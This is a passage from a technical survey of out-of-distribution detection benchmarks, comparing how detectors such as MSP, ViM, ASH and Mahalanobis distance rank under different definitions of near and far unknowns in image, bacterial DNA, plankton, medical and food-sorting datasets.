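Later work on monitoring adopts the failure definition. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies this idea to aircraft landing and treats it as a refinement of OOD detection. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a variant for the same task, in which an input is out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features the network relies on. This monitor would discard even a correct answer if the network reached it without those features.

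Failure detection is a poor substitute when the purpose is to find new classes. A biologist looking for unfamiliar species doesn't want badly lit photographs of common ones, even if the classifier got them wrong. Defining the task by the classifier's failures also makes classifiers harder to compare, as do tests fitted to a single model.

### The same detectors under different lines

Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moved the boundary between known and unknown images and measured the effect. Their classifier is a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 365 kinds of scene in a version of the Places dataset, and most of the unknown images come from ImageNet. Under the usual rule, a photograph of a bed counts as unknown because "bed" is an ImageNet class and not a kind of scene. But the classifier may well label it "bedroom",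 and most users would accept that.

They therefore decided class by class which ImageNet images should count as known. One version removes the 32 classes that the datasets share and treats the rest as unknown. Others count an ImageNet class as known if it is close enough to a scene class in WordNet. In the manual version, people counted 356 ImageNet classes as known because those classes match a scene or show objects typical of one. The table gives AUROCs. The OODL detector learns the region that known images occupy in the feature space of one of the network's layers.

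| What the detector should reject | MSP | MLS | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ImageNet classes except the shared ones | 64.4% | 69.8% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet classes outside the 56 nearest in WordNet | 64.0% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| ImageNet classes outside the 140 nearest in WordNet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 69.5% |
| Classes that people judged to be unknown | 69.6% | 75.9% | 67.5% |
| Scenes that the classifier mislabelled | 77.7% | 70.8% | 47.2% |

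Each detector is best under some definition of out-of-distribution. OODL is best with source labels or WordNet distances, MLS with manual labels, and MSP at finding errors. OODL is slightly worse than guessing at finding errors, so a developer who chose it based on the first row would have a useless monitor for misclassified scenes.

The manual row differs in more than where the boundary is drawn, because it also includes images from SUN397, a second scene dataset. Recalcati and colleagues also have doubts about the manual labels. The classifier tends to label dogs and other pets "veterinarian's office", whatever the background. If people count dogs as known because they are typical of such offices, a detector gets credit for accepting the classifier's confident but wrong label for a dog in a garden. They also say that one label for a whole class is too coarse when its photographs show very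 different scenes, but they considered inspecting every image impractical.

### Does cleaning remove the cases that matter?

The main objection to cleaned test sets is that real inputs include unclear cases. OpenImage-O keeps only images that two annotators independently labelled as OOD, and Guérin and colleagues ask about "images that are less clearly OOD". They add that the same images are not necessarily difficult for people and for a network. A test without violas, cluttered rooms and half-hidden objects may give too favourable a result if the camera will capture them in use.

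Cleaning mostly removes images that are mislabelled rather than ambiguous, so the objection that it makes a test less realistic applies only weakly to NINCO. In the audit, 59.5% of the Places images clearly showed a known object, whereas no dataset had more than 6.7% unclear images. Keeping a hayfield that is wrongly labelled "not hay" doesn't make the test more realistic. An image can also be hard for a detector without being ambiguous. The fur seals stayed in NINCO because people can establish that they are not sea lions, and a transformer trained on the full set of ImageNet labels recognised 92% of them as fur seals.

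The objection applies more strongly to ImageNet-OOD, which leaves out every animal because WordNet's categories for them are unreliable, although many individual species are distinct. This rules out the fur seal and the cat-faced spider, the two NINCO classes that are hardest for NINCO's best detector. It would also rule out the cat in the dog-or-vehicle example, even if the person using the classifier needs to know that it isn't a dog. A good score on ImageNet-OOD is evidence that a detector works on new objects and dishes, but provides little evidence about new species.

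Both test sets also leave out photographs that show a known and an unknown object together, although such photographs are common in ordinary use. A driver-assistance camera may capture a familiar car with an unfamiliar piece of debris in front of it, and accepting the image because of the car could be dangerous. A single decision for the whole image can't handle this case properly under any of the three rules. It would make sense to test on these photographs separately, with a label for each object, instead of returning them to a set of supposed unknowns.

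## Benchmark suites that combine near and distant test sets

A detector can do well on near-OOD test sets and badly on far-OOD ones, or the reverse, so a single test set can be misleading even if it is clean. Near-OOD sets test whether the detector flags new classes as unfamiliar when they resemble the known ones, while far-OOD sets reveal gross failures, such as accepting a photograph of wallpaper as a dog.

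Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, criticise the field's heavy use of far-OOD tests. They consider near-OOD detection more critical, because a new animal breed has features very similar to those of the known breeds. In one of their experiments, where detectors had to tell digits in their usual colours from digits in the wrong colours, ViM reached an AUROC of 96.5% and MSP 92.1%. On dog breeds missing from the training data, ViM fell to 40.5%, worse than guessing, and MSP to 56%. The recoloured digits still belong to known classes, so that test measures covariate shift rather than far-OOD detection. Still, a developer who saw only the digit result would have picked ViM, which did worse on new breeds.

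### Unit tests with synthetic images

Detectors that do well on new classes can still fail on inputs that look easy. Bitterwolf and colleagues supplemented NINCO with 17 "unit tests" of simple synthetic images, such as entirely black, white or grey pictures. A camera can produce such pictures when it malfunctions or something covers the lens. Each test has 400 images, with sizes and file formats copied from random ImageNet images.

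They suggest that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the test's out-of-distribution images at the threshold that accepts 95% of the known images. They count failures instead of averaging the error rates because a good detector should pass every test. An error rate of 20% on single-colour images may be unacceptable, but it would barely change an average over dozens of classes.

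ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. But the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a distance computed with all the training data as one group, was among the most reliable scores on NINCO. The table shows the share of unknown images accepted with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The cosine score uses the angle between an image's features and the class averages.

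| Score | NINCO | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 47.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 49.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cosine | 44.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On NINCO alone, ViM looks like the best of the four methods, but it accepts every blank image as in-distribution. This is possibly because a blank image activates few features and ends up near the middle of the feature space, at a moderate distance from the known classes.

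The failures depend on both the network and the score. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the Mahalanobis distance accepted none of the black, white or grey images, but ViM still accepted every white one.

### What OpenOOD v1.5 contains

Zhang and colleagues compared the test sets in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of known and unknown data. OpenOOD v1.5 specifies both for four standard benchmarks, each with two near-OOD sets and three or four far-OOD sets.

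| Known classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, Textures contains photographs of surface patterns, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard is the Hard ImageNet split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, here with 49,000 images in 980 classes. ImageNet-1K is the standard set of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of 200 of them that takes less computing power to train on. Both are tested with the same unknown classes, so researchers can see how a detector performs as the number of known classes grows.

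For the CIFAR benchmarks, the suite leaves out 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlaps with CIFAR classes. It also leaves out two older sets, resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet, because visible artefacts make their images trivial to detect. The ImageNet benchmarks had no comparable cleaning. Bitterwolf and colleagues found many known objects in sets including SSB-hard and Textures.

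Some of the known data is reserved for tuning, namely 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images and 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images. Tuning on ImageNet-1K also uses 1,763 images from OpenImage-O as unknowns.

Every near-OOD group includes a set from the same source as the known classes, such as SSB-hard for ImageNet, so the two differ little in style.

### Adding altered images of known classes

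The standard benchmarks don't show whether a detector also flags known objects that merely look unusual. For ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, OpenOOD v1.5 therefore has a full-spectrum version, which adds altered images to the known side of the test:

- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The suite samples 10,000 images evenly from the 75 combinations.
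- ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions.
- ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs of the same classes.

The unknown images stay the same, so any drop in the score comes from the altered known images. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still uses these three datasets.

On ImageNet-1K, the AUROC of MSP fell from 76.0% on the standard test to 60.8% on the full-spectrum test for the near-OOD sets, and from 85.2% to 72.3% for the far-OOD sets. Most detectors lost more than 10 points on the near-OOD sets. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. It went from three points behind MSP to five points ahead.

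Training with AugMix, which adds variety by blending several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised the SHE detector's near-OOD score from 61.2% to 69.7%. The higher score was the best full-spectrum result on the near-OOD sets in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a system usually withholds its answer when the detector flags an image, so false alarms on altered images discard correct classifications. This is a good reason to avoid flagging images the network classifies correctly, but the full-spectrum test also penalizes a detector for flagging known images that the network misclassifies, which a safety monitor should flag. These make up almost half of the known images in the test, because the network's accuracy was only 54.4% on the combined known images, compared with 76.2% on the ordinary ones. Computing the full-spectrum score separately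 for correctly classified and misclassified images would remove this conflict.

### Two rules for calling a set "near"

OpenOOD v1.5 classifies CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near CIFAR-10 because they also show particular objects. Its distant test sets contain digits, textures and scenes, which differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level statistics.

Zhang and colleagues found similarity of content too ambiguous to use with ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them and called the harder sets near-OOD. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) use the same groups and describe the same two rules in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

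If test sets are labelled near or far according to their difficulty, the near sets will be harder by definition. The nine-point gap between MSP's near and far scores on ImageNet-1K therefore shows that some test sets are harder than others, but it can't show that similarity to the known classes is the reason.

Evidence that similarity to the training data makes classes hard to detect has to come from test sets chosen without looking at detector scores. SSB-hard partly meets this condition, because Vaze and colleagues chose its classes by their distance in WordNet. Placing OpenImage-O in the far-OOD group is harder to justify by content, since it contains many ordinary objects.

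Whether near sets are harder than far ones also depends on the network. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), MSP with a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2-B, scored 88.5% on NINCO, a near-OOD set, but only 85.4% on Textures, a far-OOD set. The same detector scored 97.7% on iNaturalist, also a far-OOD set, so difficulty varied within the far group too.

Changing the known classes can also reverse the order of difficulty. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) uses sketches from DomainNet as the known data. One detector based on CLIP scored 96.5% on SSB-hard, officially a near-OOD set, but only 90.1% on OpenImage-O, officially a far-OOD set. Those labels describe difficulty for ImageNet classifiers, so anyone who trains on other classes has to regroup the test sets.

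### Grouping by distance in CLIP features

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead group test sets by four measures of distance in CLIP's features. The Fréchet distance treats each dataset's features as a normal distribution, with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$:

$$\text{FD} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

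The Fréchet inception distance is small when the two sets of images have similar averages and vary in similar ways. The kernel inception distance also compares whole datasets, but doesn't assume normal distributions. The other two measures take the known classes into account. One is the angle between an unknown image and the nearest class average, and the other is the image's similarity to the best-matching class name.

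K-means clustering then forms the near, mid and far groups. The grouping does not use the detectors' scores, so researchers can use it to test whether closer sets are harder to detect. Unlike the confusion log probability, it does not require training classifiers on the unknown classes.

The order of the datasets is fairly stable across three versions of CLIP, with rank correlations of at least 0.83 for three of the measures, although the measure based on class names varied between versions. The number of groups is less certain. Three groups fitted the smaller datasets best, with a silhouette score of 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1, which indicates only moderate separation. The same procedure produced two groups on ImageNet.

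The groups also depend on which test sets are in the collection. Adding a set much more distant than the rest may cause k-means to move a boundary and relabel a set whose distance has not changed. Publishing the distances along with the labels avoids this problem.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best type of detector depended on how far the test set was from the training data. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on the near test sets, while scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading detectors mostly measured how well the features could be reproduced from a simplified description of them.

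### No detector wins everywhere

The table gives near and far AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues' 2023 experiments, which used ResNet-18 for the first three benchmarks and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The results are a useful record but are no longer state of the art. ASH removes the weaker activations in a network's features before the network computes the logits, and KNN measures the distance from a test image to nearby training images.

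| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 78.2% / 80.6% | 82.4% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 95.7% |
| KNN | 90.6% / 93.0% | 80.2% / 82.4% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% / 93.5% | 75.0% / 81.7% | 78.7% / 91.3% | 72.1% / 92.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% / 96.0% | 88.3% / 81.4% | 84.8% / 89.0% | not tested |

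ASH scored more than ten points higher than MSP on the far-OOD sets of ImageNet-1K, but more than twelve points lower on both the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of CIFAR-10. KNN scored higher than MSP on the near-OOD sets of CIFAR-10 but five points lower on those of ImageNet-1K. Across all the methods, near-OOD and far-OOD scores on ImageNet-1K tended to rise together, but the near-OOD scores rose more slowly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because researchers had mainly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

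Outlier exposure scored highest on the two near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, at 88.3%, partly because the outliers it trained on resembled one of those sets, TinyImageNet. On the far-OOD sets, several methods that train without outliers did better.

CIFAR-100 is the exception to the rule that near-OOD sets are harder. MSP scored 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group, and the energy score reached 80.9% and 79.8%, but ViM and the Mahalanobis distance scored higher on the far group. A possible reason is that CIFAR-100 is tested on the same far-OOD sets as CIFAR-10 but has classes such as forest, mountain and road, which are much closer to a photograph of a scene than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles are. The exception is visible because the sets are grouped by content, since grouping them by difficulty would have swapped their labels.

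The choice of network can affect scores as much as the choice of detector. ASH has the best far-OOD score on ImageNet-1K in the table above, but it was little or no better than guessing when Shin and Kim (2026) tested it with two transformers on that dataset in *Don't Replace, Complement*. Its near-OOD and far-OOD scores were 53.2% and 51.6% with one transformer and 46.5% and 44.6% with the other, where guessing gives 50%.

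### How an average can hide a failure

Combining the near and far scores into one number can reverse the choice between two detectors. On ImageNet-1K, ViM is worse than MSP on near-OOD sets but better on far-OOD sets:

| AUROC | MSP | ViM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-OOD sets | 76.0% | 72.1% | −3.9 |
| Three far-OOD sets | 85.2% | 92.7% | +7.5 |
| Mean of the two groups | 80.6% | 82.4% | +1.8 |
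| Mean of the five sets | 81.5% | 84.4% | +2.9 |

ViM wins on either average, and its lead grows when each dataset counts equally, because three of the five are far-OOD. If $w$ is the weight of the near-OOD group, ViM's lead is about

$$-3.9\,w + 7.5\,(1-w)$$

which is positive whenever $w$ is below about 65%. For a system that will mostly meet new classes close to the known ones, ViM would be the wrong choice despite its higher average.

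In their main results table, Park and colleagues average the results for individual datasets, then average across all four benchmarks. This puts MSP slightly ahead of ASH, at 84.4% to 83.8%. On ImageNet-1K alone, ASH leads 88.7% to 81.5%. The overall average would mislead someone with a large convolutional classifier, because ASH's poor results on CIFAR-10 cancel out its advantage on ImageNet-1K.

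Averages within a group can also mislead. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists the three far-OOD sets of ImageNet-1K separately. With a ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance scored 89.8% on Textures but only 63.7% on iNaturalist and 69.3% on OpenImage-O. MSP scored 82.4%, 88.4% and 84.9%. The Mahalanobis distance was clearly better on Textures, although its average over the three sets was lower (74.3%, against 85.2% for MSP).

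Pooling all the images into one test would instead weight each set by its number of images, so SSB-hard, with 49,000, would count for more than the other four sets together.

A report on a detector should therefore give the near and far scores separately, followed by the score on each dataset. The separate scores in *RankOOD*, for example, show that its method came second on near-OOD data and third on far-OOD data. If the report also gives a combined score, it should state the weights and explain why they suit the intended use. Bitterwolf and colleagues go further and ask for the distribution of error rates over individual unknown classes, because a consistent improvement on most classes is stronger evidence than a better mean. The report should count failures on unit tests separately.

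The report should also name the rule used to group the test sets, the network, and its pretraining data. A ranking obtained with one ResNet-50 is weak evidence of the ranking on transformers, as the results for ASH show.

### The best results in 2026

Shin and Kim's November 2026 comparison follows the ImageNet-1K protocol of OpenOOD v1.5. Their method, PLUS, adds a second score to an existing detector. It is based on the idea that a far-OOD image usually fails to activate the typical features of its predicted class, while a near-OOD image activates them much as a known image does. A detector has to examine the pattern of those features more closely to distinguish near-OOD images from known ones.

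PLUS first learns a large dictionary of directions in the network's feature space. For each class, it selects the 16 directions that the class activates most strongly, and records how the training images of that class vary along them. For a new image, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance $z$ from the average of the predicted class, using only those 16 directions. It then puts both scores on a common scale and combines them:

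$$S(x) = \text{existing score} + 0.5\,z(x)$$

Shin and Kim added $z$, with the weight fixed at 0.5, to 18 detectors on seven networks, and the near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. Sixteen randomly chosen dictionary directions gave essentially no improvement, so adding another distance does not by itself explain the gain.

The table compares strong results from 2026 with two older ones.

| Network and detector | Source | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
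|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ASH | Zhang and colleagues | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, ASH | Zhang and colleagues | 82.2% | 96.1% |
| ResNet-50, ASH with PLUS | Shin and Kim | 81.3% | 95.6% |
| Vision transformer, relative Mahalanobis distance with PLUS | Shin and Kim | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| Swin transformer, GEN with PLUS | Shin and Kim | 81.6% | 91.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, MLS | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* | 86.4% | 92.9% |

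(GEN measures how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities. The figures in the last row are averages of the published scores for each dataset.)

On the standard ResNet-50, PLUS raised ASH's near-OOD score by about three points and barely changed its far-OOD score. The older combination of ASH and AugMix still scores slightly higher on both, but it requires retraining the network, whereas PLUS works with one that is already trained. A natural next experiment is to add PLUS to the network trained with AugMix.

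The highest near-OOD score in the table comes from a newer network with one of the simplest detectors. The network's pretraining data contain the classes of SSB-hard, so part of its lead may be due to leakage. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked for such an effect on NINCO by comparing unknown classes that occur in ImageNet-21k with those that don't. They found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped, which suggests that better features in general explain much of the gain, at least on NINCO.

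CLIP-based methods have a similar gap between near and distant test sets. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) compares each image with the names of the known classes and selected other names. With ImageNet-1K as the known data, it reached 84.2% on NINCO and 96.7% on Textures. With CIFAR-100, it reached 84.2% on CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on handwritten digits, which are now too easy a test to tell good detectors apart.

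An AUROC just above 80% is far too low for most uses. With a threshold that catches 95% of the near-OOD images, ASH with PLUS wrongly flags an average of 61% of the known images. For the far-OOD sets, the figure is 19%.

A newer test set is harder still. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for unknown classes in the ImageNet validation set itself. Other researchers had relabelled its 50,000 images and failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each of these 2,597 images with the help of a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples of similar known classes, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They confirmed that 655 images show something outside the known classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish originally labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 show a known class, and 980 remained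 ambiguous.

These 655 images are close to the training data both in style and by human judgement, because they come from the same source as the known images and people had already mistaken them for known classes. About 1.3% of the images that standard benchmarks treat as known are therefore really unknown, but this has little effect on those benchmarks. A perfect detector that gave these images the same scores as other unknowns would still have a measured AUROC of 99.3%.

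Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, including several pretrained on very large collections. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the known images, every combination also accepted at least 51% of the unknown ones. With only 655 images, the margin of error is about four percentage points, too small to change the result. The best detectors' error rate on this test set was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO.

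## Held-out classes in biology, medicine, industry and text

Removing dogs from a network's training data is an artificial test, because dogs were never really unknown. In other fields, new classes arise naturally. Biologists discover new bacteria, patients have unfamiliar diseases, and cigarette butts fall among the almonds on a sorting machine. Tests based on such cases show whether classes close to the training data are still the hardest to detect, and whether the detectors that work best on photographs also work best on other kinds of data.

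### Splitting bacteria by year of discovery

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a test for classifiers that identify bacteria from DNA. Such classifiers could help doctors diagnose infections such as sepsis. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to still-unknown bacteria. The test's ten known classes were discovered before 2011. Sixty classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 serve as unknowns for tuning the detectors, and sixty discovered after 2016 serve as unknowns for testing them. The researchers cut each genome into sequences of 250 letters (A, C, G or T), about the length that sequencing machines produce.

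A random split could treat a class discovered in 2018 as known and one discovered in 1950 as unknown, a situation no laboratory has faced. Biologists probably found the common and easily grown bacteria first, so later discoveries may differ systematically from earlier ones. Splitting by year preserves any such difference, which a random split would hide. It also makes the tuning realistic, because a laboratory can adjust its detector using recent discoveries but not future ones. It isn't obvious which split is harder, since a late discovery may be a strange organism or a close relative of a familiar one.

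Ren and colleagues first trained a model to predict each letter from the ones before it, and treated a sequence as unknown if the model gave it a low probability. This worked poorly because the probability depended heavily on the share of G and C in the sequence, which varies widely among bacteria. They therefore trained a second model on copies of the sequences with some letters randomly replaced. The second model, $p_{\theta_0}$, learns the general mix of letters but not the finer patterns. The score compares the two:

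$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

Both models give a high probability to a sequence that is probable only because of its mix of letters, so the ratio largely cancels the effect of the letter mix. A low ratio suggests an unknown class. The table lists AUROCs for the bacteria and for a far-OOD image test, with small pictures of clothing as the known data and handwritten digits as the unknowns.

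| Score | Clothing against digits | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.4% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 94.2% | 52.5% |
| Average of 20 classifiers | 85.7% | 69.5% |
| Probability under one model | 8.9% | 62.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 99.4% | 75.5% |

The Mahalanobis distance did better on the images than everything except the likelihood ratio, but it had the lowest AUROC of all the methods on bacteria. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because the known and unknown bacteria are mixed together in the same family tree, whereas clothing and digits look quite different. (Fort and colleagues' pretrained transformer later reached about 77% on the bacteria.)

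The researchers measured how close each unknown class was to the known classes by comparing how often short runs of letters occur in their genomes, and took the smallest distance. More distant classes were easier to detect. The correlation between distance and AUROC was 0.57 for the likelihood ratio and 0.28 for the 20 classifiers, so distance explains about a third of the variation between classes for the likelihood ratio and 8% for the classifiers.

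### Who decides what counts as near

In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) divided 92 classes of plankton images from Daya Bay in China according to the needs of a monitoring programme. The 54 known classes are common and include jellyfish, which can clog the water systems of nuclear power plants. The 26 near classes are related to the known classes in form or ecology but are rarer or less important to monitor. The 12 far classes consist mostly of bubbles, particles and body fragments. Seven public datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number images, form a second far group.

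Some of the near classes are very close to known ones. For example, "Cyclopoid Type A with egg", a small crustacean, is a known class, while "Cyclopoid Type A" is an unknown one. A detector that accepts the animal without eggs is wrong according to these labels, but a biologist who only wants to count cyclopoids probably wouldn't mind.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) had more control over the classes in *ICONIC-444* because they collected the objects themselves. They dropped the objects through an industrial sorting machine and photographed each one once against a blue background. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 387 food classes and 57 non-food classes. They defined four tasks, where the known data are 7 classes of almonds, 12 of wheat, 29 of seeds and kernels, or 324 of undamaged food. All other foods are near-OOD, non-food objects such as glass and stones are far-OOD, and photographs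 from four public datasets are "extreme-OOD".

This rule is clear but crude. For the wheat classifier, the near group contains other grains that look almost the same as wheat, but also coffee beans and sweets. For the classifier of undamaged food, the near group contains foods that the researchers damaged on purpose, such as pasta with holes drilled in it. Whether drilled pasta is a new class or a known class that looks different depends on what the factory wants to do with it.

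In medicine, it is even harder to separate new classes from new conditions. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, combined 14 datasets into three benchmarks:

| Known classes | Altered images of known classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides: dividing cells, lookalikes, other tissue | Other scanners | Other cancers, in people and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
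| Gallbladder surgery: six instruments, or none | Smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| Brain MRI: healthy or Alzheimer's disease | Another scanner or type of MRI | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | Heart and abdomen |

Most of the near sets are separate datasets rather than classes removed from the training data, and some show known classes. For example, dividing cells are a known class even when they come from a dog's tumour, and the CT scans show the same people as the MRI scans, with the same diagnoses. Gutbrod and colleagues call a dataset near-OOD if its context differs enough that they expect the classifier to become unreliable. This definition makes sense for a hospital, but a good score on these sets isn't necessarily evidence that a detector recognises new diseases.

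Gutbrod and colleagues want to know whether a detector can flag altered images of known classes, because medical training data are often too limited for a classifier to work well on images from a new scanner. OpenOOD v1.5 does not share this goal.

### Are the near sets still harder?

The table gives near and far AUROCs for four scores. The plankton results are for a ResNet-18, and the food results are averages over the four tasks and two types of network.

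| Test | MSP | MLS | Mahalanobis distance | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton; far: bubbles and particles | 93.9% / 92.8% | 94.5% / 92.4% | 86.2% / 91.6% | 91.9% / 94.9% |
| Plankton; far: public datasets | 93.9% / 82.0% | 94.5% / 74.7% | 86.2% / 99.4% | 91.9% / 99.8% |
| Tissue slides | 55.9% / 80.9% | 56.6% / 83.0% | 63.2% / 90.9% | 62.7% / 84.8% |
| Surgical instruments | 50.2% / 32.5% | 40.2% / 34.3% | 76.5% / 51.5% | 81.1% / 55.3% |
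| Brain scans | 53.5% / 78.5% | 49.5% / 69.7% | 96.2% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% |
| Food; far: non-food objects | 79.9% / 85.9% | 78.3% / 85.1% | 82.3% / 87.8% | 85.5% / 93.6% |
| Food; extreme: public photographs | 79.9% / 81.0% | 78.3% / 69.4% | 82.3% / 92.2% | 85.5% / 97.1% |

Near sets were harder for all four scores on tissue slides, on brain scans, and on food against non-food objects. On surgical instruments, the far sets were harder, and 19 of the 24 detectors that Gutbrod and colleagues tested did worse on them than on the near sets. MSP scored 32.5% on the far sets, well below chance.

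One of the two far sets, 1,000 images of bowel polyps, helps to explain this. Only ten of the images show an instrument. The classifier was highly confident that the polyp images showed no instrument, and it was right about nearly all of them. As with the oranges behind the flying fox, the test penalises a correct answer. The other far set shows eye surgery with real instruments, so this can't be the whole explanation.

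For networks trained on plankton, the public datasets were much harder to detect than new kinds of plankton with MSP and MLS, but much easier with the Mahalanobis distance and ViM. MLS also did worse on public photographs than on unfamiliar foods. A network trained only on plankton may confidently assign a street scene to a plankton class even though the scene's features are highly unusual. Scores based on the features can detect this. But public photographs also differ from plankton images in camera, colour and background, so an AUROC of 99.8% on them is very little evidence that a score can detect new species.

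None of the detectors is good enough for a sorting machine. Krumpl and colleagues argue that losing 5% of its good almonds is too much for a factory, so they also set the threshold to accept 99% of the known objects. The best detector, GRAM, checks whether features in several layers of the network occur together as they did in training. At the 99% threshold, it still accepted 55% of the unfamiliar foods and 37% of the non-food objects. Even when the threshold was set to accept only 95% of the known objects, GRAM accepted 91% of the wood pellets and 58% of the cigarette butts in the almond task.

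### Detectors that changed rank

ViM did worse than MSP on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, but it led by 5.6 points on unfamiliar foods and averaged 80.7% over the three medical near groups, compared with 53.2% for MSP. ASH, by contrast, was among the best detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, but when Han and colleagues used it with a ResNet-50 trained on plankton, it scored 54.0% on the near classes, compared with 93.4% for MSP.

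Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based scores succeed on their tissue and surgery images because the features of the known images are more compact, so unknowns stand out. They attribute this to pixel brightness, which varies less than in ImageNet, and to the small number of classes in medical datasets. Krumpl and colleagues give much the same explanation for the success of these scores on objects against a plain background.

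Uniform images can't be the whole explanation, because the plankton images also come from a single source, and there MSP and MLS beat ViM on near classes with a ResNet-18. The number of classes may matter more. The plankton classifier has 54 classes, while the medical classifiers have three, seven and two. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits. MSP, GEN and temperature scaling (which divides the logits by a constant) therefore ranked the brain scans in the same order, and all three scored 53.5%. Scores computed from the features use far more information.

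Feature-based scores may also benefit from differences between scanners and hospitals. ViM separated the known brain scans from the near-OOD ones with an AUROC of 98.4%, and from the altered scans of healthy people and Alzheimer's patients with an AUROC of 98.8%. On tissue slides, the two AUROCs were 62.7% and 59.7%. ViM therefore responded about as strongly to a new scanner or scan type as to a new disease.

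The highest-ranked medical detector, which combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network, averaged 96.1% on the near sets. It was nearly perfect on a dog cancer recorded with a different scanner at a different institution, but did much worse on another human cancer, where the scanner and institution matched the known images and only the type of cancer had changed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of the detector's success comes from covariate shift. They also fitted its weights on validation images from the same near-OOD datasets they used in the test, which a hospital facing an unforeseen disease could not do.

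The ranking on plankton also depends on how the researchers chose the networks. Han and colleagues reported each detector with whichever of nine networks gave it the highest test score. They call ViM the best detector overall, and it reached 96.3% on near classes. With the ResNet-18, more than ten other detectors beat ViM on near classes. The best was DICE, which uses only the most important weights of the last layer and scored 95.1%. A monitoring programme has to choose its network before it encounters the unknown species, so a result for one fixed network is a better guide.

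### When the system has to find the object first

An image classifier always gives an answer, but an object detector (a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them) can also overlook an unknown object. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, show that the usual evaluation doesn't count this failure, because it scores only the boxes the network draws. One network trained on driving scenes drew no boxes on 59% of the images in one set of unknown objects, so those images had no effect on the AUROC.

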